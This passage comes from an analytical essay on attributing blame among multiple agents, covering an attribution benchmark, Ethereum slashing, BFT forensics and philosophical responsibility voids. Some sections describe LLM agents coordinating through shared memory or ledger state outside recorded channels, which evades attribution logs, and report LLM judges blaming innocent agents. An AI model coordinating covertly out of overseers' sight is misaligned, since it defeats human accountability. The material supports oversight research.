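| Two orders, either enough to cause the accident | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
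| The same two orders, but a lock blocks one | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A halt stops one dangerous order, and a later one causes the accident | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| A supervisor fails to give a required halt | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| An agent introduces an error and others pass it on | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.433 | 0.452 |

Audita's error was 0 for every type. The first two types have identical transcripts, so a method that uses only the transcript must give both the same verdict. Audita can tell them apart because it also has sensor data showing whether each order took effect. That part of its advantage comes from better evidence, and a language model with the same data might also get both right.

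In another 300 incidents, the cause was outside the system and no agent was responsible. The judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita never named one, but its task was easier because no agent's message led to the outcome, so it had no candidates to consider. The judges' result is still alarming for anyone who plans to use such a judge after a real accident.

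Du and Chen also held back 74 incidents of a type they had not used during development. In each, a machine starts during maintenance and hits a worker because nobody gave the required halt order, though every command the agents did give was proper. Audita identified the missing halt every time. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the agent that failed to give the order as a possible culprit.

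The same team designed the accidents, the ground truth and the system under test. They wrote separate code to calculate the ground truth, which guards against programming errors, but that code and Audita use the same definition of responsibility. A score of 0 therefore shows that Audita applies the definition correctly, but not whether the definition is a good one. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently agreed with human judgements.

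The accident types are based partly on 42 public records of robot accidents. Eleven of those accidents involved a missing safeguard, such as an absent supervisor, and seven involved a machine that started unexpectedly. Only one involved an error passed down a chain, and none had two causes that were each enough to cause the accident. Du and Chen included that last type because legal scholars and philosophers have long found it difficult.

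CulpaBench also leaves out most of the ways agents react to one another. When a rerun removes an order, it also removes any order that cites it, but no agent issues a replacement, so a backup agent that would have stepped in stays idle. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the 2015 definition of cause often goes wrong when agents react to one another in ways like this.

### Can the incident be rerun?

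Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that investigators can rerun the agents exactly. This requires fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and a server that runs one replay at a time, because processing several requests together can slightly change the arithmetic. A firm can arrange this for a model on its own machines, but usually not for a commercial model it uses over the internet.

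For those models, Audita compares reruns with and without the alleged cause, and it can need a large number of them. With 100 reruns of each version and a 5% limit on false reports, removing the alleged cause has to lower the observed risk by about 30 percentage points more than the chosen margin before Audita reports a cause. With 1,000 reruns of each, the reduction has to exceed the margin by about 9 points. Sardianos and colleagues add that if a provider changes its model without notice, the reruns may no longer represent the original system, in which case they would withhold any causal claim.

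Computing time is another limit. The search took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting candidate messages and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added message. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. Each incident needs only about 118 kilobytes of storage.

### Who holds the keys?

The next assumption is that nobody steals a signing key, though insiders may use their own keys for any malicious purpose. If a thief used P1's key, the theorem that protects innocent agents would not protect P1 in practice.

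Sardianos and colleagues are less trusting and assume that the suspects produce the record and that some log operators may be colluding with them. Their proposed system, HANSARD, uses recorders outside the agents' control and lets investigators name a principal only if independent recorders in different organisations agree. Where Audita issues an exoneration note, HANSARD would report only that it had found no cause within the limits of its search. This wording seems safer, but HANSARD is only a design, and nobody has measured whether it works or what resources it would need.

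### Influence that never becomes a message

Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Du and Chen broke this assumption in their simulation by moving 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility on average, but in 1,200 incidents it never assigned any agent too much responsibility.

This result is reassuring about false accusations, but less so about exonerations. An agent that broke a duty because somebody had poisoned a shared file would still be in breach, while the person or agent that poisoned the file might not appear in the verdict. A firm also can't learn from the simulation how much of its own agents' coordination goes unrecorded.

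In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and a place to store notes. The prompts didn't mention other agents, and each agent had reason to think the store was its own. The experiment was run in two separately built versions. When the agents shared a store, both found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each had a private store, there were no runs in either version where both found it.

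A small change in the instructions could stop this behaviour. Agents using GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs when given the advice "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 runs without it.

Asking these agents to cite their sources would not have helped much, because the store didn't show who had written each entry. An agent could mistake another agent's entry for its own earlier note. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating shared storage as a communication channel, with separate areas for different agents and a log of its use. HANSARD proposes recording every write to shared memory, but concedes that an influence through an unmonitored channel would leave no gap for anyone to notice.

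The balance in the stock ledger is such a channel. If A's sale reduces it to 3 and B therefore refuses a customer, A has affected B without sending it anything. To record that influence, the system would have to treat each reading of the balance as a message and link it to the sales that produced the figure. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes the same process on blockchains, where the shared state has a public history. One agent's transaction changes that state, and the new state prompts another agent to act.

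## Ethereum: provable blame on a shared ledger

Audita's verdict on an agent depends on the duties somebody registered for it, and reaching that verdict can require rerunning the incident. Ethereum, a public blockchain, imposes the same duties on everyone, and one kind of offence can be proved without a rerun. Its rules forbid certain pairs of signed votes, and anyone who has such a pair can prove which key signed both. Proving which person or company was using the key is much harder.

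A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend together, without a central operator. They collect transactions into blocks, and each block refers to the previous one, which puts the transactions in order. Two blocks conflict when they both follow the same previous block. Suppose Mira has 10 ETH, Ethereum's currency. In one block she pays all of it to a car dealer, and in a rival block she pays the same 10 ETH to her brother. Either payment is valid alone, but the ledger can include only one. If the dealer hands over the car and the ledger then keeps the rival block, the dealer has given up the car without being paid.

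Validators choose between rival blocks by voting. A validator is a signing key with a deposit of ETH, known as its stake, and its vote counts in proportion to that stake. CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush* reports over 900,000 active validators and about 38.6 million ETH staked. One company can run thousands of validators.

### The two voting rules

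The dealer needs to know when a payment has become permanent, a property called finality. Casper FFG, the part of Ethereum's protocol that provides finality, comes from *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017). Researchers are now drafting a successor, as Zanolini explains in *Why Ethereum Needs a Dynamically Available Protocol*.

Validators vote on checkpoints rather than on every block. In the 2017 design, every hundredth block is a checkpoint, and checkpoint heights count up from 0 at the first block. A vote links a source checkpoint to a later target on the same branch. The target becomes *justified* if validators with at least two thirds of the stake cast the same vote and the source is already justified. The first block counts as justified from the start. A justified checkpoint becomes *finalised* when another two-thirds vote links it to the checkpoint directly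 after it.

Two rules restrict what a validator may sign:

- **No double votes.** A validator must not sign two different votes with the same target height.
- **No surrounding votes.** A validator must not sign one vote that spans another. If the votes run from s₁ to t₁ and from s₂ to t₂, their heights must not satisfy h(s₁) < h(s₂) < h(t₂) < h(t₁). A vote from height 2 to height 5, for example, surrounds a vote from 3 to 4.

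Buterin and Griffith prove that if two thirds of the stake follows the protocol and new blocks keep arriving, validators can always finalise another checkpoint without breaking these rules.

### Why a conflict exposes a third of the stake

Two checkpoints conflict if they are on different branches. *Accountable safety* means that two conflicting checkpoints can both be finalised only if validators with at least a third of the stake have broken a rule. Those validators' signatures prove that they broke it.

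Suppose there are 99 validators with equal stakes, so that 66 make up two thirds. Mira's payment to the dealer is on branch A, her payment to her brother is on branch B, and each branch has a finalised checkpoint at the same height. At least 66 validators voted for each checkpoint. That makes at least 132 votes from 99 validators, so at least 132 − 99 = 33 validators voted for both. Since the two targets have the same height, each of these validators cast a double vote.

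Now suppose the finalised checkpoint is at height 3 on branch A and at height 6 on branch B. To finalise height 3, at least 66 validators must have voted for the link from 3 to 4, so branch A has justified checkpoints at both heights. Branch B's justified checkpoints form a chain of links from the first block up to height 6. If that chain included a different checkpoint at height 3 or 4, two checkpoints at the same height would be justified, and there would again be 33 double voters, by the earlier count. The chain must therefore jump over both heights, for instance with a link from 2 to 5. At least 66 validators signed that link and at least 66 signed the link from 3 to 4, so at least 33 signed both and broke the rule against surrounding votes.

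*Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes the wider Ethereum protocol, reports that researchers have also verified the theorem with Coq, a program that checks proofs.

The argument does not use the but-for test. Suppose 70 validators had voted for each branch. At least 41 would have voted for both, and there would be signed proof against all of them. But removing any one of them would leave 69 votes on each side, still enough to finalise both checkpoints, so no single validator would be a but-for cause of the conflict.

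### Penalties that grow with company

Anyone who finds two forbidden votes can submit them for inclusion in a block. Ethereum then slashes the validator, which means taking some of its stake and expelling it. In the 2017 design an offender lost its whole deposit. The current penalty depends partly on how many other validators offend at around the same time. eth2book's *Part 2*, from Benjamin Edgington's guide to Ethereum, gives the formula for this correlation penalty:

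correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's stake, T is the total stake, and S is the stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. For a validator with 32 ETH:

| Share of all stake slashed in that period | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 0.01 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

A slashed validator loses its whole stake if validators holding one third of all stake are slashed around the same time, since that is the smallest share that could finalise two conflicting checkpoints. The penalty is smaller for an isolated double vote, which is almost certainly an accident and threatens nobody, than for thousands at once, which may be an attack.

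Ethereum's penalty for each validator rises as more validators are slashed together, whereas degrees of responsibility shrink as more agents take part. The rising penalty makes more sense for deterrence, because if conspirators split a fixed fine, a large conspiracy would be cheap to join. But it can also fall on validators who never conspired. eth2book warns that a bug in popular software could get many of its users slashed at once, and each would then lose more than if the bug were in a less popular program.

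Ethereum also charges an initial penalty, which it cut sharply in its 2025 Pectra upgrade. *Staking Penalties on Ethereum's Consensus Layer* simulates an accident in which an operator is slashed on 8,192 staked ETH. The operator loses 270.55 ETH in total under the old rules and 22.48 ETH under the new ones.

The protocol can't penalise a validator that has already withdrawn its deposit, so Buterin and Griffith proposed holding a departing validator's deposit for about four months. They also expect users to update their copy of the chain every month or two and to refuse any later attempt to replace finalised history. Otherwise, people who once controlled two thirds of the deposits could withdraw them and then use their old keys to write a rival history.

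### Forty validators in September 2025

Slashing is rare. Rated Network, which tracks validators, counts 573 slashed keys in 151 incidents. According to eth2book, almost every case happened because an operator ran the same key on two machines, perhaps to stay online if one failed. The known exception was an attack on a service that passes blocks to validators.

On 10 September 2025 Ethereum slashed 40 validators that used SSV, a system that divides a validator's signing key among several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes two separate incidents. One validator signed two conflicting votes at 11:51 UTC, and 39 others followed at 13:17. SSV traced the 39 to one cluster within eight minutes and contacted the company Ankr, which shut down the affected operators at 13:45. Two hours later, Ankr confirmed that during maintenance it had mistakenly run a second copy of the validators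 outside SSV.

SSV's logs contained no double votes, so each copy had apparently voted only once and, according to its own records, followed the rules. Similarly, neither agent in the oversold stock case broke its rule alone. Ethereum, however, applies its rule to the key, so it could slash the validators without finding out which copy was at fault.

Outsiders had more trouble identifying the operator. Operators can add free text, called "graffiti", to their validators' blocks. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) lists the names Allnodes, SSV and StakeFi among the graffiti on the slashed validators' blocks. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, initial reports pointed to those three, but further investigation connected most of the validators to Ankr. The graffiti was a poor guide because anybody can type such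 a label, as with the "oai" package names on RubyGems.

Blame was even harder to assign for the single validator. SSV found only one of the two signatures in logs from six operators, so it concluded that the other came from outside its system.

| | Single validator | Group of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signed both votes | Proved by the signatures | Proved by the signatures |
| Operator of the extra copy | Not identified in SSV's post-mortem | Ankr, by its own account |
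| Reason for the extra copy | Unknown | A maintenance mistake |

SSV had an interest in clearing its own software. Ankr's admission supports SSV's conclusion about the 39 validators. The evidence for the single validator is much weaker because it consists of a signature missing from SSV's own logs.

The deposit may belong to yet another party. Ankr is a liquid staking provider, which pools customers' ETH and gives them tradable tokens in return. *Staking Penalties on Ethereum’s Consensus Layer* explains that such pools generally spread slashing losses over all token holders, so a customer who has never had access to a signing key can pay for a technician's mistake. Who bears the loss depends on a contract that the protocol does not enforce. When Ethereum slashed six validators in March 2026, Lido's *[Incident] Minor CSM Operator Slashing* said that a bond posted by their operator would cover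 the whole loss, which it estimated at less than 1 ETH.

Even the operator's name is often unavailable. Ten of the 15 operators with the most slashings in Rated Network's list appear only as an Ethereum address.

Slashing also covers only a short list of offences. In October 2026 somebody diverted the block rewards of 18 validators belonging to MetaMask, which makes a crypto wallet. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reports that the rewards, worth less than $1,000, went to an address funded through a service that hides the source of funds. Sending a reward to the wrong address breaks neither voting rule, and although every transfer was public, the address did not identify the thief. MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators as a precaution.

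### When the culprits leave no proof

Casper's designers chose rules that make it easy to prove who broke them. They dropped two rules from an earlier version so that anyone could judge an offence without knowing the state of the chain. Other protocols can be equally safe in normal use but leave much less evidence when they fail.

In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this property *forensic support*. They study protocols that let computers, called replicas, agree on a value as long as fewer than a third of them are dishonest. If more are dishonest, two honest replicas may accept different values. They ask how many culprits an investigator could then prove guilty, and how many honest replicas' records the proof would require.

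One of their examples is HotStuff, a protocol that works in rounds. A replica that has locked onto one value may vote for another only if the leader shows it a certificate, signed by about two thirds of the replicas, from a later round than its lock. A dishonest replica can switch on the strength of an older certificate. Sheng and colleagues compare three versions of HotStuff that differ only in what a signed vote includes about the certificate. For 100 replicas, of which the protocol can tolerate 33 dishonest ones, their results are:

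| Information in the vote | Most dishonest replicas the analysis can handle | Honest replicas' records | Culprits proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate's round number | 66 | 1 | 34 |
| A hash of the certificate | 66 | 34 | 34 |
| Nothing | 34 | 66 | 1 |

If a vote includes the certificate's round number, the vote itself proves that the certificate was too old. If it includes the hash instead, an investigator also has to find the matching message from the leader. If it includes neither, a culprit can refuse to reveal which certificate it saw. The stock ledger had the same gap because it didn't record reads. All three versions of HotStuff are equally safe as long as no more than 33 replicas are dishonest, so a designer who tested only for safety and speed would have no reason to add the field.

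Whether blame can be proved also depends on how replicas authenticate messages. In one version of PBFT, an older protocol, replicas sign every message, and one honest replica's records are enough to convict 34 culprits. Another version uses message authentication codes for votes. These codes rely on a secret shared by the sender and recipient, so the recipient knows who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have forged it.

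Sheng and colleagues prove that this version's records cannot establish that any particular replica was dishonest. They construct two scenarios with identical records but different groups of 34 dishonest replicas. Any verdict that correctly blamed the culprits in one scenario would blame honest replicas in the other.

### Who failed to speak?

All of these proofs start from something a culprit signed. If 34 of the 99 validators stop voting, the remaining 65 votes are one too few to finalise anything, but nobody has signed anything forbidden. Audita can treat an omission as a cause where somebody has registered a duty, but an investigator must first establish that the message was never sent. This can be hard because a validator that didn't vote can look the same to everyone else as one whose vote the network dropped.

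Operators' own reports show that votes can go missing for varied reasons. Launchnodes (2026) blamed a February outage on a bug in a data centre's routers. In April, SenseiNode lost a disk in São Paulo, and another operator's *[Post-Mortem] Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* describes a corrupted database. Each would have appeared on the ledger only as missing votes.

Ethereum penalises validators that don't vote, without establishing why they didn't. When the chain fails to finalise for a long time, an *inactivity leak* drains their stakes until the validators that do vote again hold two thirds of the total. If 34 of 99 validators with equal stakes were silent, each of the 34 would have to lose about 4% of its stake, rising to about 51% if 50 were silent.

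The leak can penalise validators who are being censored. Suppose 50 of the 99 validators refuse to include the other 49's votes in the chain. Buterin points out in his forum post *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper* that the protocol cannot distinguish this from 49 validators going offline through their own fault. Penalising both groups would let an attacker make honest validators lose money until they left, while penalising only the apparently silent group would spare the censors. For severe cases, Buterin suggests that the 49 start their own chain and let the market choose between the two.

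Someone joining later would find that choice difficult. *Babylon* (2022) considers attackers who build a private chain while honest validators continue the public one. Each group is inactive on the other's chain and loses stake there, so a newcomer shown both chains cannot tell which group attacked. *Babylon* proves that without further trust assumptions, no protocol of this kind can give everyone irrefutable proof of who caused a stall, even if the network delivers every message on time.

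*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) shows that some attribution is possible under the further assumptions that fewer than half the validators are dishonest and that the network is unreliable less than half the time. When a round makes no progress, each validator signs a statement blaming those it did not hear from as expected. In rounds when the network works, honest validators do not blame each other, so a majority cannot blame an honest one. A validator that a majority blames in most rounds must therefore be dishonest.

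The full method also selects which rounds to count, so that culprits cannot avoid identification by spreading their silence across rounds. With 99 validators, at most 45 of them dishonest, and a network that fails a fifth of the time, the method is guaranteed to identify 27 culprits after a stall. *SoK* (2026), a survey of related protocols, notes that the method adds votes only to detect and attribute stalls.

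Ethereum has not adopted this method, and Lewis-Pye and colleagues describe Ethereum's inactivity leak as a heuristic. They also prove that no method can work once half the validators may be dishonest. Any procedure that let an honest minority convict attackers with its own signed statements would also let the attackers convict honest validators.

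## Outcomes that no single agent can answer for: responsibility voids and an impossibility theorem

Ethereum can punish a double voter because one key has signed two votes that the rules forbid together. Many bad outcomes involve no such offence. Each participant's part is on record and looks small or defensible, and it is unclear whether anyone is to blame for the outcome. This problem arose in government long before it arose in software. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

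Thompson asks whether each official helped to cause the outcome, and whether that official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he argues that his approach can hold more officials responsible than people assume, because many familiar excuses fail. For example, "someone else would have done it" can't clear one official without clearing every colleague in turn. But he concedes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, an investigator can add up every individual fault and still find much less blame than the harm seems to warrant.

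### When nobody is responsible

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person chose autonomously, the choice was a causal factor, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A causal factor is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each sale in the three-agent ledger is a causal factor because any two sales together exceed the stock, but one alone does not.

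A responsibility void is an outcome that several people's actions produce but for which none of them is responsible. In an example from Braham and van Hees (2018), *Voids or Fragmentation*, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. One goes to the station and the other to a café. Neither had an option that would have made them less likely to miss each other, so neither is responsible.

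Committees are more controversial. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes three people deciding whether to interview a job candidate. They vote on three criteria and invite the candidate if each criterion gets a majority.

| Question | A's view | B's view | C's view | Committee's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the candidate a good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
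| A good teacher? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| A good administrator? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Good enough on all three to invite? | No | No | No | Yes, so it invites |

All three members think the candidate falls short, yet the committee sends an invitation. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded from a similar case that nobody is responsible for such a decision. Braham and van Hees disagree. They argue that each member could have voted no on everything, so all three are responsible if tactical voting is acceptable.

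Duijf and Van De Putte describe a committee in which even tactical voting doesn't help. Three experts advise on a farm policy. The committee will adopt it if a majority expects no new inequality among farmers and the majority views on two other questions match: whether the policy will produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs one. All three experts vote "no inequality, surplus, no need", so the committee rejects the policy. Even if that was a mistake, an expert who didn't know the other votes could not have chosen a safer way to avoid rejection.

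| Votes of the other two | Expert votes "surplus, no need" | Expert votes "no surplus, no need" | Expert votes "surplus, need" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "surplus, no need" (what happened) | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| "Surplus, need" and "no surplus, need" | Adopt | Reject | Adopt |
| "No surplus, no need" and "no surplus, need" | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

Each alternative does worse than the actual vote in some case, and the same is true of the votes not shown. Every expert did as much as possible to avoid rejection, so nobody is responsible for it. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that this can't happen if each criterion always counts in the same direction. Here a surplus counts for the policy only if the country needs one. Software has the same feature when two agents edit one program, because either the old function name or the new one works as long as everyone uses the same one.

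The oversold ledger with two agents fits what Braham and van Hees call an epistemic void, in which people act on beliefs that are justified but false. A and B each read a balance of 10 and had no reason to expect another sale. Braham and van Hees consider such voids too peculiar to worry about in committees, but admit that this is less convincing elsewhere. Slow agents that share a database commonly act on outdated figures.

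### The price of ruling out voids

An organisation can rule out voids, but it must then accept a different drawback. Suppose a hiring vote ties between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote decides it for Ben. Ben and Alice are theorists, and Ben and Charlie are men. Whoever voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a theorist but not for it hiring a man, while whoever voted for Charlie is partly responsible for it hiring a man but not a theorist. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They prove that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome. They would accept fragmentation, even though it makes comparing two people's shares of responsibility contentious.

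Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it could at some point have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, they prove that somebody is always responsible if and only if the procedure is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events includes a point where one agent can settle the matter either way. A dean who passes an unpopular decision to a committee therefore remains responsible for it, because the dean could have decided it alone and no committee member could.

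Their missile example suggests that the test is too strict. Two officers must turn their keys together to launch a missile. If one refuses, then under the test neither is responsible for the missile staying in its silo, because neither could have guaranteed a launch. But surely the officer who refused bears some responsibility.

Shared responsibility is just as hard to avoid. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when agents act in turn, any procedure that never makes two of them responsible for the same outcome must be an elected dictatorship, in which the agents choose one of their number to decide alone. A warehouse could set this up by giving a single stock controller the power to accept or refuse every sale, but every sale would then have to wait for the controller.

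### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim a broader result in *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026). They argue that once AI agents in a feedback loop with people become autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals is legitimate.

The paper represents people and agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one party's output influences another. The theorem concerns loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's update goes back to the diagnostic model.

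An agent's *executive autonomy* is the probability that it does something outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Its *epistemic autonomy* is the fraction of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs don't reveal. The product of the two is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 for the diagnostic model and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 for the recommender. Let *a* be the lowest such product among AI agents in these loops, here 0.175.

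A legitimate division of responsibility has to satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Anyone with a share had a causal effect on the outcome |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing their own action and what they had observed |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share reaches a set minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

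The proof is short:

1. Take the smallest loop, with *n* members, and an outcome that only those members can affect. By attributability, nobody else has a share.
2. By a lemma, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because predicting it means predicting an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden.
3. By the foreseeability bound, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
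4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call 1 − 1/*n* the Accountability Horizon, which is 2/3 for a loop of three. If *a* is 0.7, the shares can total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least 10% of the responsibility is left with nobody. The contradiction does not use non-vacuity.

None of their three worked examples is beyond the horizon. The hospital is far below it, at 0.175, and the trading firm is close, at 0.621 against a horizon of 0.667. The government office has no mixed loop. To get past the horizon, they raised the trading agents' autonomy until *a* reached 0.700.

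They also generated 3,000 random systems, each with five people and five AI agents. Every system below the horizon had a shortfall of zero, and every system above the horizon with a mixed loop had a positive shortfall. As they acknowledge, this checks only that the model is internally consistent. The shortfall comes from the same formula as the horizon, so no other result was possible.

The reported averages are also puzzling. In the most densely connected systems, the smallest loop almost always has two members, so the horizon is 0.5. A system exceeds this horizon only if all five of its agents do, which should happen in about one in 12,000 systems with the uniform random values that Tibebu and Shemtaga describe. Yet they report an average shortfall of 0.28 for such systems from a sample of 1,000, so their sampling probably differed from their description.

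### Why the proof fails

The proof of the theorem fails because the lemma in step 2 is false. Tibebu and Shemtaga show, at most, that a member has little information about the outcome, and they conclude from this that the member must give it a low probability. That does not follow, because someone who knows nothing about a coin still gives heads a probability of one half.

Suppose a buyer and two highly autonomous AI agents (*a* = 0.9) form a loop that chooses between two suppliers. Each member gives each result a probability of about 50%, and each member's own action shifts that probability by a few percentage points. Shares of one third each then satisfy all four axioms, even though the loop is well beyond the horizon. The lemma, however, implies that nobody could foresee either result with more than 10% probability, so at least 70% of the responsibility would belong to nobody. The lemma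 leaves out the outcome's ordinary probability, although an intermediate formula in the paper's appendix includes it.

The claim that legitimate divisions exist below the horizon also fails. Suppose two human drivers each take a risk that has a 1% chance of causing a crash. The foreseeability bound limits each driver's share to at most 1%, so at least 98% of the responsibility is unassigned, even though the example involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

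Step 1 also has a gap. It holds that people outside a loop can't affect its outcome because they can't change how its members respond, but outsiders can change what the members respond to. A supplier who feeds false prices into a purchasing loop affects what it buys, and could bear a share of the responsibility.

The axioms conflict whenever the contributors' probabilities for an outcome add up to less than 1. This is true of most surprising accidents, whether or not they involve software.

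Even a repaired theorem would apply to few systems if it kept the same horizon. The product of two fractions can exceed 2/3 only if both fractions do, so every AI agent in a mixed loop would have to act outside its supervisor's approval more than two thirds of the time. Most firms would switch off such an agent. The horizon also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, so adding members makes responsibility easier to assign, which is the opposite of the problem of many hands. The theorem doesn't cover the oversold ledger, because the two sales form no loop with a person.

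The foreseeability bound is the axiom most open to rejection. A driver who runs a red light may have had only a 1% chance of hitting anyone, but nobody would cap the driver's responsibility at 1%. Responsibility depends on whether the driver should have recognised the risk. Thompson similarly requires only that an executive should have anticipated the kind of mistake that occurred, not the particular act.

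Completeness is doubtful for a different reason. If the shares measure blame, they need not add up to 1, because a terrible outcome can follow from small faults or from none. If they measure who has to pay or explain, completeness is more reasonable, but foresight is then a poor limit on responsibility. A firm can owe a customer a refund for an oversale it could not have predicted. The four axioms look compelling together only if "responsibility" means blame in one and an obligation to put things right in another.

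Attributability is optional for the same reason. The person in charge of a warehouse's stock can owe an explanation of the oversale without having caused it. Tibebu and Shemtaga partly recognise this. They note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and that assigning responsibility to coalitions could also resolve it.

### Duties assigned in advance

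The strongest reply to all these results is to decide who must answer for something before it goes wrong. Thompson calls this prospective design responsibility. An organisation names particular people to monitor how it works and to fix its structural defects or recommend fixes. If a disaster follows from a defect they ignored, it is clear whom to blame, even if hundreds of people contributed.

In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (multi-agent systems), Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) build such duties into software. In their agent organisations, an *account-taker* may demand information about a task and an *account-giver* must supply it. An agreement between them specifies when the taker may ask and what the answer must contain. The giver must also have control over the task and know what is happening. A giver can gather accounts from other agents, but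 the chain must end with an agent that took on the task.

They implemented this for a simulated factory cell in which robots press metal plates. One agreement deals with a shortage of plates:

| Part of the pattern | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | The feed belt moves plates to a table |
| Account-taker | The rotary robot, which may ask at any time |
| Account-giver | The feed belt |
| Required account | The number of plates left |
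| Response | The rotary robot slows production if 10 or fewer are left |

Suppose the supplier announces a delay. The rotary robot asks for an account, and the organisation's software obliges the feed belt to answer. The belt checks its inventory and reports four plates. The robot then cuts production to 30% of normal speed. It would have chosen 70% with five or more plates, and stopped with one or none.

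Nobody is at fault here, and Baldoni and colleagues deliberately separate accountability from blame and liability. They argue that treating accountability only as a search for a culprit wastes information, and that a sanction can end the duty to explain, because a sanctioned agent has no further obligation.

In the stock ledger, the selling agents could be the takers and the database the giver, whose duty is to report all units already promised. The database can do this only if agents register a sale before they agree to it. Writing the agreement would reveal that gap before the first oversale.

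This reply has weaknesses. Thompson points out that many people also design an organisation, often over decades, so he looks to future oversight instead of searching for past designers. His remedy adds overseers, and so involves even more people. They should be both independent and well informed, but people usually learn how an organisation works by making friends inside it, which can make them less independent. An overseer with no power to change anything would be a scapegoat, though the requirement of control guards against that if the organisation takes it seriously.

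The factory pattern also depends on somebody predicting a shortage, because an interaction that nobody imagined has no agreement attached to it. The feed belt reads its answer from an inventory, whereas a language model might make one up. Baldoni and colleagues consider an account reliable because it can be traced to a responsible agent, but tracing a false account only identifies who gave it. In an open environment like RubyGems, only the operator can impose such duties on strangers' agents, by making the duties a condition of entry.

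### Holding the group answerable

Another reply is to hold the whole group answerable. Pettit argues that if a group escapes responsibility whenever its members do, people have an incentive to organise themselves so that nobody ever has to answer. Thompson agrees that society needs some way to sanction organisations, and notes that a court can fine a company without first deciding whether the company is a moral agent.

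Thompson objects to holding only the group responsible, because this treats careless and careful members alike, and individuals still bear the penalty and carry out the reforms. The 9/11 Commission chose not to assign individual blame, partly because its leaders feared that naming names would break the commission apart. Thompson thinks this made its report a worse guide for later officials. Braham and van Hees add that it is hard to say who belongs to a group, and that responsibility based on membership alone can fall on almost anyone.

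For software agents, much depends on who owns them. If one firm owns A and B, the firm is already a group that can answer for what they do, with a bank account, managers and the power to change the ledger. The customer whose order never came can go to the firm without knowing which agent sold what. The firm should answer to the customer and also assign duties internally, because it still needs to know which procedure failed.

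If A and B belong to unrelated resellers, calling them a group doesn't create a common fund or give anyone authority to change how they work together. A court can still make several owners liable for one loss. But when thousands of agents each contribute a little (diffuse causation), most of the owners may have done nothing that anyone would want them to stop doing. The operator of the shared ledger or market is then a better candidate to hold responsible, because it can see the combined activity and change the rules for everyone.

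## Laws that assign an AI agent's acts to developers, deployers and users

A court can make a firm pay for what its software did without deciding which program was at fault. This is easiest when one firm runs all the software, as in a 2024 case against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the chatbot on the airline's website said that customers could buy full-price tickets and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

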